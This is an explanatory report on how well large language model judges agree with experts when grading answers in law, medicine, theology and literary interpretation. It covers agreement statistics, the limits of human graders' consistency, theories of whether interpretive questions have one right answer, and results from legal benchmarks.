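# Can a general language model reliably judge answers in law, medicine, theology and literary interpretation?

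## What is a model judge, and how is its agreement with experts measured?

A model judge is a large language model prompted to grade, compare or check answers written by people or other models. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. Most judges are general models, trained for all purposes rather than for the field whose answers they grade. Model judges first became common for everyday chat, where strong early ones matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). They have since spread to specialist fields. In health, they now score answers against criteria that experts wrote. In law, teaching tools and benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing AI systems) have settled on much the same design since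 2025, according to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of ways to grade legal answers.

Model judges are attractive because expert grading is slow and expensive. A law exam answer runs to many pages, and an expert has to read them all, so students get little individual feedback before the exam that counts. Nagl reports that writing a single item and its grading criteria for PLawBench, a set of Chinese legal practice tasks, took about three hours of expert time. Even short factual answers take a lot of work to grade well. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had three professionals grade each of 1,994 answers, for a total of 5,982 human grades, after a training phase and a pilot of 350 tasks. A model can grade the same answers quickly, cheaply and repeatedly.

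A model judge's grades are easier to check in some fields than in others. Running a program shows whether it crashes, and a proof checker can test a proof. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that where no such check exists, human judgement itself defines the correct verdict. This is true of many questions in law, medicine, theology and literary criticism. These fields are interpretive traditions, in which trained people apply shared texts, methods and authorities to open questions, and several answers may be defensible. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, a study of the coding of political texts, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) adopt the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's idea that a text has no meaning independent of its readers, so two careful people can read one passage differently without either being wrong. German examination law recognises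 this by giving candidates the right not to have a solution marked wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, even if it differs from the model solution. Experts in these fields therefore disagree to some degree, and one can hardly expect a model judge to agree with them more closely than they agree with each other.

### What the judge receives and returns

Suppose a shopkeeper puts a watch in the window with a £20 tag, meaning to write £200, and a passer-by comes in and offers £20. A law student is asked whether the shopkeeper must sell the watch at that price. The student answers that there is no contract yet, because the shopkeeper has not accepted the offer.

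In the simplest format, the free score, the judge receives the question, the student's answer and a request for a grade from 0 to 10. It returns a number such as 7, perhaps with a sentence of explanation. The prompt contains no grading standard, so any standard the judge applies comes from its training.

A lecturer can supply a reference answer written or approved by an expert, such as "The display only invites customers to make offers, and the shopkeeper may refuse this one." The judge then rates how well the student's answer matches it. In the version that Han and colleagues used, the judge returns 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match and 4 for an exact one. It does this under two separate prompts, which present the two texts in different orders, and the final score is the average of the two verdicts, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In an interpretive tradition, using a single reference risks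 giving a low score to an answer that reaches the same result by different reasoning, such as one based on the law of mistake.

General criteria are the same for every question. The judge might grade answers on both the watch and murder from 1 to 5 for accuracy, structure, use of authority and clarity. A task-specific rubric is written for one question. For the watch, it could give 2 points for stating that a window display is an invitation to make offers, 1 point for identifying the passer-by's words as the offer, and 1 point for concluding that the shopkeeper may refuse. The judge returns a yes or no for each item. Nagl recommends adding up the points with ordinary code, because models sometimes add wrongly. The choice of rubric can change the verdict a good deal.

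In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two students' answers and returns "A" or "B" for the one it judges better. Many such comparisons produce a ranking, but not a grade that would still hold with a different set of students. A student who receives only the letter also gets no reasons for the choice. Judges tend to favour an answer because it comes first or second in the prompt, so careful users run each comparison twice, once in each order.

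Real systems mix these formats. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had a model reason through freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their judges compared its reasoning with the court's, which served as the reference. For each of the four steps of the legal test, the judges gave a yes or no for whether the step was present and a mark out of 5 for how fully the model had carried it out.

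### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of a judge is percent agreement, the share of items on which its verdict matches the expert's. It can be very misleading. If an expert marks 80 of 100 rubric criteria as met and 20 as not met, a judge that always returns "met", regardless of the answer, has 80% agreement with the expert.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall proportions of "met" and "not met". Then

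κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the lazy judge Po is .80. The chance of both saying "met" is .80 × 1.00, and the chance of both saying "not met" is .20 × 0, so Pe is .80 as well, and kappa is 0 / .20 = 0. Now take a second judge that also says "met" 80 times, and is in line with the expert on 72 of those and on 12 of its 20 "not met" verdicts. Its percent agreement is only a little higher, at 84%. But Pe has dropped to .80 × .80 + .20 × .20 = .68, and kappa comes to .16 / .32 = .50.

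Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Its practical advantage is that it can handle any number of raters, missing data, and ordered scales on which a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. Alpha estimates chance from the pooled verdicts of all raters, while kappa keeps each rater's proportions separate, so the two can differ slightly.

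Macro-F1 is a measure taken from classifier testing. For each label, precision is the share of the judge's uses that the expert confirms, and recall is the share of the expert's uses that the judge matches. The label's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

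| | Judge that always returns "met" | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | .50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −.11 | .50 |
| Macro-F1 | .44 | .75 |

Kappas from .41 to .60 are conventionally called moderate and those from .61 to .80 substantial, but the labels are arbitrary. Kappa can also be misleadingly low. When nearly all verdicts fall in one category, chance agreement is so high that a few stray verdicts can bring kappa to zero or below. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which concerns the extraction of reasoning from court judgments, two sets of ratings agreed exactly on 78.6% of items and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −.11. The three law students who graded the human rights cases for Raina and colleagues agreed 97% of the time on whether a step was present, with a kappa of .14. A low kappa alongside a high percentage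 of agreement may therefore mean that nearly all the verdicts fell in one category. To tell whether this is so, one needs both figures and preferably the spread of the verdicts.

Some researchers would drop the chance correction. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that it is irrelevant when the truth is known, and that researchers should instead count how often a judge is right within each class. That seems correct for fields with an answer key. But in an interpretive tradition, the "truth" is usually another reader's verdict, so researchers can only measure agreement.

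### Grades on a scale

When answers receive grades rather than yes-or-no verdicts, researchers often report a correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of grades follow a straight line. Rank correlation (Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau) measures only whether the two sets put the answers in the same order. Neither measures whether one set of grades is higher overall than the other.

German law exams are graded from 0 to 18, with a pass mark of 4. If an examiner gives five scripts 2, 3, 5, 8 and 11 points, and a model judge gives them 5, 6, 8, 11 and 14, both kinds of correlation are a perfect 1. Yet every grade is three points too high, and two candidates who failed have now passed. Nagl notes that such an error is harmless when the grades are only used for ranking, but decisive when they determine who passes.

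The intraclass correlation can detect a shift in level between graders. It is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between graders or noise. Of its several versions, the one for absolute agreement counts a grader's general severity or leniency as error and gives about .75 for the five scripts above, while the one for consistency ignores it and gives 1. If a report does not name the version, readers cannot tell whether the figure would have revealed a lenient judge. Weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement more the further apart the two grades are, can also detect a shift in level.

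Han and colleagues put 54 models from 2025 or earlier through both kinds of test. The task, matching short answers to a reference, was easy, and the human graders had an average kappa of .80 with each other. Thirty-six models correlated with the average human grade at .80 or better. Only 27 of those also agreed with individual graders about as closely as the graders agreed with each other, or more closely.

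### One expert or a panel

Many studies compare the judge's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other. When the first is higher, they conclude that the judge has reached or passed human level. This comparison is often unfair to the humans because it measures the judge against the mean or majority verdict of a panel, but each expert against only one other expert.

A panel's mean grade is easier to match than one expert's grades, because averaging cancels individual quirks. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays. The reliability of one professor's grades was .58, and that of the mean of all 17 was .96. This fits the standard formula for the reliability of a mean of k graders, k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of one grader. An eighteenth professor, exactly as good as the rest, would correlate at about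 .58 with any one colleague and at about .75 with the panel mean (the square root of .58 × .96). A model judge that correlated at .75 with the panel mean could therefore be said to "beat" the professors when it was only as good as one more professor. With a panel of three, the inflation is smaller, from .58 to about .68.

Published comparisons often have this flaw. In one test of legal research answers, model judges reached kappas of .71 to .73 with the majority verdict of three attorneys, while the attorneys reached .64 with each other. For the reason just given, Nagl does not take the higher kappas as evidence that the judges outperformed the attorneys.

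A simple remedy is to compare the judge with one person at a time. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, does this. Six people labelled 90 model responses, two people to each response. The judge's kappa with single annotators was .71, slightly below the annotators' kappa of .76 with each other. The two figures are comparable because both measure agreement between individual raters.

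### The alternative annotator test

Another remedy is to leave one expert out of the panel and check whether the judge or that expert is closer to the rest. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) uses a simple version of this test. Four people rated the stance taken in each of 40 statements, and leaving out each rater in turn gave 160 comparisons. The model was closer to the mean of the other three raters in 36 comparisons, the left-out rater was closer in 10, and 114 were ties.

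*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this idea into a formal procedure. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have all graded. The procedure leaves out the first expert and, for each item, compares both the judge's verdict and that expert's with the verdicts of the remaining experts. For labels, the measure is the share of the remaining experts who gave the same label, and for grades it is the typical distance from theirs. The judge gets credit for each item on which it does at least as well as the left-out expert, and the expert gets credit on the same terms, so a tie counts for both. In the stance example, pooled over the four raters, the model would get credit for 150 of the 160 pairs (94%) and the humans for 124 (78%).

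The next step is to test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the first expert's share minus ε, a discount in the judge's favour. If it is, the judge wins against that expert. One repeats the whole procedure for every expert, with a correction for running several tests at once. If the judge wins against at least half of the experts, it passes, and Calderon and colleagues hold that one may then use it in place of a human annotator.

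This does make the comparison like for like, since the judge and the expert are measured against the same remaining panel. But the meaning of a pass depends heavily on ε, the discount for the money and labour that a model saves. Because experts are expensive, the recommended ε is highest for them, at .2, compared with .15 for skilled annotators and .1 for crowd workers. A judge can therefore pass against experts while doing measurably worse than they do. The original trials used six models that are now old, with GPT-4o among the best. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above .3, and nearly every one failed when it was below .05. A reported pass is therefore hard to interpret without the value of ε. Readers also need to know how well the experts agreed with each other, because weak or erratic annotators are easy to match.

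This test can also mislead when most verdicts are the same. In a dataset of graded summaries, one small model had the highest score under the new measure but a correlation of only .12 with the human grades. On one of the four qualities graded, the annotators had given the top mark 89% of the time, and this was the only model that gave it about as often.

A theorem in the same paper shows that, when the verdicts are labels, the judge that does best under the test is the one that always reproduces the majority vote. For interpretive traditions, this is a more troubling result. Suppose four of five examiners reject an answer and the fifth accepts it for good reasons. A judge that also accepts it scores worse on that item than each of the four who rejected it. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified test for subjective tasks that gives minority verdicts more weight.

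Unlike the original, the successor test in Omar and colleagues does not require the same people to grade every item. For each item it draws three human verdicts at random, replaces one with the judge's, and compares the alpha of the mixed panels with that of the all-human ones. By default the judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than a tenth. The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets, including irony, moral judgement and the quality of summaries. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a recent model, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. Results depended most on the task, with every model passing on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none on persuasiveness. The test needs caution in contested fields. In simulations, a judge that followed the larger of two camps passed easily, while one that followed the smaller rarely did.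 Where human agreement fell below .1, a judge that answered at random began to pass, so the test is advisable only when the humans reach an alpha of at least .2.

### Reliability and validity

Comparing judges with each other, or one judge's verdicts across repeated runs, is cheaper than using experts. This measures reliability, meaning how consistent the verdicts are, but it is a poor guide to whether they are right. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent across runs. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) documents judges that return almost the same verdicts on every run but are severely biased towards answers in one position in the prompt.

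Agreement between different models is hardly safer to rely on, since models may share their errors. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, two leading models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 items, a kappa of .60. The kappa between the human readers was .17. Comparing only the models would have given a reliability about three times what the human labels could support.

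Raina and colleagues found the same pattern in law, with recent judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). When scoring how fully each legal step had been carried out, the judges had an alpha of .41 with each other, while the three senior law students had an alpha of .09. The judges' correlations with the students' average mark ran from .16 to .33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but no valid substitute for people. The evidence for reliability is good, but the conclusion about validity is less certain than it looks because the students' average is itself unreliable. By the averaging formula, three graders with a reliability of .09 produce a mean with a reliability of about .23, and even an ideal judge could correlate with that mean at only about .48. (The calculation is rough, as alpha is not quite the quantity that the formula assumes.) GPT-5.5's .33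 is not obviously a failure against that ceiling, so the study is only weak evidence that the judges are invalid, though it cannot show that they are valid either.

When a judge and an expert differ, the judge may be wrong, the expert may be wrong, or both verdicts may be reasonable. Nakamura and colleagues found that the last case was common. They had 13 models and three doctoral students classify texts from 14 political science studies under identical instructions, and compared each model with one student at a time. In the studies with higher human agreement, the models matched that student about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed about a text, and 66% of the time when they disagreed. Much of what a simple agreement score would count as model error was on texts that the students also disagreed about.

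Nagl, following the literature on educational testing, calls a score valid for a given use when evidence supports each step from the answer to the decision based on the score. Agreement with experts is only part of that evidence, because experts' grades have their own faults. Human graders of law exams give higher marks to longer answers, legible handwriting and legal jargon. A model judge that had learned only to favor length and jargon would still agree with them to some extent, even if it could not tell a good legal argument from a bad one.

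## How far do the experts agree with each other, and can two answers both be right?

Experts who grade the same answers separately often disagree, even when they share a training and have the same model solution in front of them. Researchers have measured this in law since at least the 1960s. Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, describe how 16 American law schools put the same one-hour question in their contracts exams. The professor at each school sent in five answers, and every professor then graded all 80 on a five-point scale. This is the study mentioned above, in which reliability was .58 for one professor and .96 for the panel's mean. (Nagl counts 17 professors, which makes no difference to the second figure.)

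Klein and Hart regarded .58 as high agreement, but someone who knew no law could predict the professors' average grade fairly well. The average grade from two laymen correlated with it at .63, and a combination of the student's admission test score and the length of the answer correlated at .68. Another professor's grades would have correlated at about .75. A model judge that correlates at .7 with a panel of law professors may therefore have done little better than a formula that ignores the argument. Length is relevant, since a longer answer may cover more issues. The professors also shared some standards of substance. In a follow-up, *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* (1970), Linn, Klein and Hart found that high grades went to essays that dealt with major rather than minor issues and argued both sides.

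German graders also differed widely. For *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* (2024), Hufeld had 23 of them grade student scripts from a second-year mock exam in administrative law in Munich. Each grader marked ten of the 15 scripts, so every script received 15 or 16 grades. They had a model solution but no point scheme, and Hufeld asked them to grade as they usually would. On the 18-point scale, a script's highest and lowest grades were 6.47 points apart on average. One script's grades ran from 4 to 14 and another's from 3 to 11. Four scripts averaged below the pass mark of 4, yet 27 of their 61 grades were passes.

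The gap between the highest and lowest grades grows with the number of graders, so 6.47 points overstates the disagreement a candidate with one or two examiners faces. The standard deviation, which averaged 1.85 points, is a better guide. If grades follow a bell curve, two correctors picked at random would differ by about two points on average, and 28% of grades would fall more than two points from the script's mean. Some correctors were stricter overall than others, but this explains only part of the disagreement, since one corrector gave two scripts their lowest grade and a third script its highest. Hufeld warns against applying the results to the German state exam, where the examiners have more experience.

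Hufeld's intraclass correlations also show how much such a figure depends on the choice of answers. For three sets of five scripts they were .62, .86 and .50. The correctors disagreed about as much on the set with .86 as on the other two, with the standard deviation for a script averaging 1.80 points, against 1.76 and 1.98. But that set contained an outstanding script with a mean of 14 and a clear failure with a mean of 3, and disagreement between correctors lowers the coefficient less when the answers differ widely in quality. Both experts and model judges will therefore get higher coefficients on a mixture of excellent and very poor answers than on a set of middling ones.

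Correctors' marks differ partly because nobody has told them how much each part of the answer is worth. In *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2025) had one group of correctors use a scheme with points for each step and another group work without it. According to Nagl, the spread in marks was 2.94 points with the scheme and 5.25 without. The scheme helps correctors apply the same standard, but their agreement doesn't show that the standard is good.

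### Physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a collection of health conversations with AI responses. For part of it, physicians judged whether a response met a given criterion, for example on referring the user to emergency care. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each a combination of conversation, response and criterion, and 94% of the cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because they answered "met" 77% of the time, they would often have agreed by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, works out to only about .36.

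Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician explained 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts and the identity of the criterion 15.8%. They place the remaining 81.8% at the level of the individual case. Their statistical model had no separate term for the case, so the 81.8% also contains ordinary differences in quality between responses, on which both physicians may have agreed. It is therefore not the share of disagreement that hard cases cause. A rough calculation from the split rate (half of .225, divided by the total variance of .181) suggests that differences between physicians on the same case make up about 62% of the variance. On that estimate, about a fifth of the total variance is included in the 81.8% but is not disagreement.

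The decomposition shows that strict and lenient physicians were not the main source of disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion also explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled the conversations for uncertainty. The graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was unclear. They disagreed on 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. The odds ratio for medical uncertainty was 1.01, with a confidence interval from .82 to 1.25, so any effect is probably small.

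The physicians were judging whether a response met a criterion, so their agreement does not show that physicians agree about contested medicine. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a response should have admitted doubt. Criteria about hedging had the lowest disagreement rate of any group, at 19.2%, and criteria about asking for context had the highest, at 30.0%. The type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

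Diagnosis is a more direct test of whether physicians agree about medicine, and they agree least on borderline cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists reached 75.3% concordance overall but 48% on borderline abnormalities.

### Literature and theology

For literature, the nearest equivalents are studies of how readers mark student work. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton asked 53 readers to sort 300 papers by American college freshmen into nine grades. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, and they had no common standard. The median correlation between two readers was .31. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven.

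This study went further than most in separating noise from principled difference. More than half of the variability was random or peculiar to one reader. In the rest, Diederich and colleagues found a substantial core of agreement and five "schools of thought", groups of readers who valued the same things. The number five is tentative. In an earlier and much smaller analysis, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) found three weak groupings among 20 readers and conceded that they might be due to chance.

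School exams in England come closer to literary interpretation, because candidates write about set texts. For *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), the exam regulator Ofqual used answers that senior examiners had already given a "definitive" mark. These were mixed in with examiners' ordinary scripts, and the examiners marked them without knowing which they were. Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers* gives the average probability of receiving the definitive grade as just over 50% in English literature, about 85% in physics and about 95% in French. But Tes also reports that the probability of being within one grade of the definitive one was above 95% in every qualification Ofqual examined.

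Ofqual's method counts any departure from the senior examiner's mark as an inconsistency. In a later report, *Marking consistency metrics an update*, Ofqual acknowledges that some responses may have more than one legitimate mark and that the probabilities would be somewhat higher if the metric allowed for this. The gap between literature and physics may therefore reflect careless marking, defensible differences in interpretation, or both.

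There appears to be no comparable study of professional critics grading each other's interpretations, or of religious scholars independently grading the same theological answers. Theology therefore has no established rate of human agreement to compare a model judge against, so a test of a judge has to use the agreement among the scholars who take part in it.

### Error, missing information and plurality

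The meaning of a disagreement between an expert and a model judge depends on why experts disagree with each other. Sometimes an expert slips, by overlooking a paragraph or by grading more harshly at the end of a long pile. The clearest sign of a slip is that the same person gives a different verdict on a second reading. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw a borderline biopsy again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Nobody graded the same answer twice in HealthBench or in Hufeld's experiment, so the share of such slips in their figures is unknown.

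Researchers can also look for error by comparing a grader with many colleagues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Noise in Law School Grading* describes research by Adam Chilton and colleagues, who rate law professors as better graders the more closely their grades correlate with students' final averages. A low correlation may indicate careless grading, but it would also result from testing a skill that other courses neglect.

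If the expert has made a mistake, a judge that disagrees with the expert may be right. The average of a panel's grades is then a better target than one person's grade, although averaging does not remove biases the panel shares. Klein and Hart's professors gave somewhat higher grades to neater handwriting (a correlation of .25), and adding more professors would not have removed this bias.

Experts may also disagree because they make different assumptions about missing information. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a child's fever without giving the child's age, and two physicians have to decide whether the reply should have recommended going to hospital. One may picture a newborn and the other a ten-year-old. Similarly, graders without a point scheme have to decide for themselves how many points to deduct for a missed issue. A model that disagrees with an expert in such cases may only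 have made a different assumption. Evaluators can check this by giving both the missing fact or rule and asking them again. If the model and the expert then agree, their original disagreement was not evidence that the model was an incompetent judge.

In other cases the experts have all the facts, read carefully and still differ, because their tradition supports more than one standard or conclusion. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish two ways this happens with words. An ambiguous term has several separate meanings, as "harmful" may refer to physical or emotional harm. A vague term, such as "tall", has one meaning with an uncertain boundary. Two examiners may mean different things by a "convincing" argument, or mean the same thing but disagree about how strong an argument must be to qualify.

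When examiners fall into groups with different standards, averaging their grades is misleading. If half would give an essay 4 points and the other half 14, the mean is 9, a grade that none of them would give, yet a judge that returns 9 will look excellent when scored against the mean. It is better to compare the judge with each group separately and check whether its reasons hold up by that group's standards. A lasting difference between groups is legitimate only if each side has reasons that the other recognises as relevant, even if it finds them unpersuasive. Persistence alone is not enough, because a group of examiners might consistently reward neat handwriting.

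### Is there one right answer?

Even when both sides have good reasons, one of them may still be wrong. In *A Matter of Principle* (1985) and *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that nearly every legal question has a right answer, even when good lawyers disagree. One of his examples is an 1889 New York case about a man who murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The court's majority refused him the inheritance, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong, while a dissenting judge would have applied the will as written.

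Dworkin observed that both sides were arguing about what the law already required, and neither thought the law left the question open. On his account, law includes the principles that best explain and justify its statutes and precedents. The right answer follows from the interpretation that does best overall at fitting the existing legal material and making it look morally good. A developed legal system contains so much material that exact ties between interpretations should be very rare. It may be impossible to prove the answer to everyone's satisfaction, but Dworkin held that a claim can be true without such proof.

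H. L. A. Hart had taken the opposite view in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that general words have a settled core of meaning and an uncertain fringe. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly keeps out cars, but it may not settle whether it keeps out roller skates. In such cases the judge has to choose, and so makes a little new law. Dworkin could reply that principles settle these cases too. John Finnis's objection, in a 1987 essay on *Law's Empire*, is harder to answer. He argues that fit and moral appeal can't be measured on a common scale, so if one interpretation fits better and another is morally more attractive, there may be no fact about which is best overall. He compares the task to finding the English novel that is both shortest and most romantic.

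Dworkin replied that "there is no right answer" is itself a legal conclusion, which needs its own argument and does not follow from uncertainty. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it does not supply the missing scale. The dispute matters less for grading than it seems to. If Dworkin is right, only one of two opposed answers is correct, but both candidates may still have argued well, and the examiner can find the right answer only through more legal argument of the same kind. One can therefore accept Dworkin's thesis and still think it unfair to fail the candidate who reached the other result.

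The literary critic Stanley Fish argued that agreement about what a text means comes from its readers rather than from the text. In *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980), Fish recalls leaving a column of linguists' surnames on a blackboard and telling his next class, which was studying religious verse, that it was a poem. The students interpreted it without difficulty, connecting "Jacobs" with Jacob's ladder and "Thorne" with the crown of thorns. Fish concluded that readers find the features of a poem because their training leads them to, rather than noticing those features first and then deciding that the text is a poem. People who share such training form an interpretive community, whose standards make some readings acceptable and rule out others.

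The most serious problem for this view is explaining how a community could discover that it has misread a text. If a community's habits produce whatever it finds in a text, the text cannot correct those habits, yet readers do give up interpretations because a passage doesn't fit. Fish can reply that the habits also determine what counts as not fitting, which is consistent but makes his theory very hard to test. E. D. Hirsch had offered a fixed standard in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), the meaning the author intended, which he distinguished from a work's significance for later readers. On Hirsch's view, two critics who seem to contradict each other may be talking about different things. Fish would answer that working out an author's intention itself requires interpretation. On either view, an examiner must say what the interpreter was supposed to look for before grading the interpretation.

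W. B. Gallie's "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956) concerns words such as "art", "democracy" and "social justice". These words express approval of achievements with several parts, and people can reasonably rank those parts differently. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. Gallie imagines a sport in which the champion is the team that plays best, with no agreed way of scoring style. Some supporters admire speed and others strategy, and no neutral rule can settle who the champions are. The supporters can still give reasons, and sometimes one changes sides because of a good argument.

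Gallie argues that people in such disputes share a single concept, rather than using one word for two, because all sides trace their use back to the same admired example, as rival Christian movements do to the early church. Christine Swanton's more serious objection, from 1985, is that endless disagreement about justice does not show that no account of it is best, because people may keep disagreeing about a question that has an answer. Gallie's argument therefore shows that a dispute can stay reasonable indefinitely, but not whether one side is right, and that is enough to make a lone dissenting expert worth listening to.

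### Rules that make room for several answers

Examiners have to mark answers even though philosophers have not settled the matter. In 1991 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that, in exams that control entry to a profession, an examiner may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong. The court derived this right, mentioned above, from the constitutional freedom of occupation. German lawyers call it the answer latitude (*Antwortspielraum*). As Nagl explains, it protects the result and not the mark, so a defensible solution with weak arguments may still earn fewer points than a stronger one. The courts check fully whether an examiner has marked a defensible answer as wrong, but they are much more reluctant to review an examiner's view of how persuasive or well organised the answer was.

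German law thus allows different examiners to set different standards for the same task, just as it allows more than one answer, but each examiner must apply their standard equally to every script. Some of the spread that Hufeld measured would therefore be lawful.

This latitude is hard to apply because an early decision can change the rest of an answer. Suppose a model solution for the watch in the shop window finds that there is a contract, worth 4 points, and then discusses whether the shopkeeper can escape it because of the mistaken price, worth 6. A candidate who defensibly denies that there is a contract has no reason to discuss the mistake. Nagl points out that grading this answer out of 10 penalises a legally defensible position, while grading it out of 4 lets a shorter answer earn full marks. The examiner has to decide how to make the two approaches comparable. If the candidate was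 wrong to deny the contract, the examiner is not allowed to count the same error again in the steps that follow from it.

Universities pass these principles on to their markers. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Korrekturleitfaden*, a guide to marking, warns against sticking rigidly to the model solution, which often covers only one of the possible approaches. Any well-reasoned solution that the marker can follow may in principle earn a good grade. If many students take an approach that the model solution omits, the guide advises markers to ask whoever set the exam how to treat it.

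In Islamic law, valid rulings can differ between schools. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) covers four Sunni and three Shi'i schools, which share many sources but use different methods to derive rulings from them, so they can reach different rulings from the same text. For example, the Qur'an (5:6) mentions having "touched women" among the conditions that require purification before prayer. The Shafi'i school takes this to include ordinary skin contact. The Hanafi school reads it as a euphemism for intercourse, so for its followers a touch of the hand does not invalidate ritual washing.

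Classical Muslim jurists disagreed about whether two conflicting rulings could both be right. Some held that every qualified jurist who reasons properly about an open question is right. Others held that God knows a single correct answer, which only some jurists reach. This second group could cite a saying of the Prophet that a judge who strives for the right ruling earns two rewards if he finds it and one if he errs. Even on this stricter view, people could legitimately follow a ruling that scholars of another school thought was wrong.

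Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge an answer by whether its reasoning is coherent within a school's own method, rather than against a single correct answer. Answers can still be wrong in many ways under this standard. For example, an answer that presents the Hanafi ruling on touch as the Shafi'i one is wrong, even though the ruling itself is valid.

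## How closely do model judges match lawyers and law examiners?

Model judges agree well with lawyers when ranking AI systems over many answers. When checking whether an answer meets a single criterion, the best recent ones agree with a lawyer almost as well as another lawyer would. Results are much more mixed when they grade whole answers. One model ranked student exams in nearly the same order as the professor, while another gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three judgments that an official committee had failed.

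Nagl lists 19 automatic graders of open-ended legal answers. For seven of them, the original studies do not report how well the human graders agreed with each other or with themselves. (Nagl's survey also covers some of Nagl's own work, so it is not an entirely independent guide.)

### Ranking AI systems

Many benchmarks exist mainly to show which AI system is best, and for that a judge only has to rank the systems correctly. GreekBarBench, from 2025, uses AI systems' answers to Greek bar exam questions. Experts marked the important passages in each reference answer to guide the judge. Agreement was measured by soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the judge's confidence that one system is better than another with the experts' confidence, across all pairs of systems. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Nagl reports that, with the marked passages, the judge reached .86 against the experts' combined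 scores, while one expert reached .85 against another. The judge again had the easier target, since combined scores are easier to match than a single expert's.

A model judge given five general criteria ranked ten systems on their press releases about German court decisions in almost the same order as experts did, with a rank correlation of .94.

A judge can rank systems well and still grade single answers poorly, because random errors tend to cancel out in an average. Suppose that every answer by system A is half a point better than the matching answer by system B, and that the judge's marks vary randomly around the correct ones with a standard deviation of two points. Given one answer from each system, the judge would prefer A about 57% of the time. Given 100 answers from each, it would rank A first about 96% of the time. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, however. If the judge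 gives longer answers an extra half point and B's answers are longer, A will not come out reliably ahead even over a thousand answers.

Other results in Nagl's survey fit this explanation. In LexRubric, a Chinese benchmark, the judge's ranking of models had a Kendall's tau of .80 with the experts', while its verdicts on single criteria had a kappa of .59. For summaries of Swiss court decisions, a judge's ratings had a correlation of only .26 with the experts'. ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a summary shares with the reference, did equally well. In JudgmentBench, GPT-5.4's ordering of answers to the same legal task had a correlation of at most .38 with attorneys'.

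On Brazilian exams for magistrates, several model judges ranked the competing systems almost identically, with a Kendall's W of .98 out of 1, but the study compared the model judges only with each other, not with human graders.

### Checking single criteria

Legal Research Bench is an American test of 413 legal research questions, for which attorneys wrote yes-or-no criteria. On 341 verdicts on such criteria, model judges from three companies agreed with the majority of three attorneys at kappas of .71 to .73, compared with .64 between the attorneys.

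A fourth attorney would have agreed with the majority of the three slightly more than the model judges did, assuming that half the criteria are met and that each attorney is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Under these assumptions, two attorneys would agree with a kappa of .64, as they did here, and a fourth would agree with the majority with a kappa of about .76.

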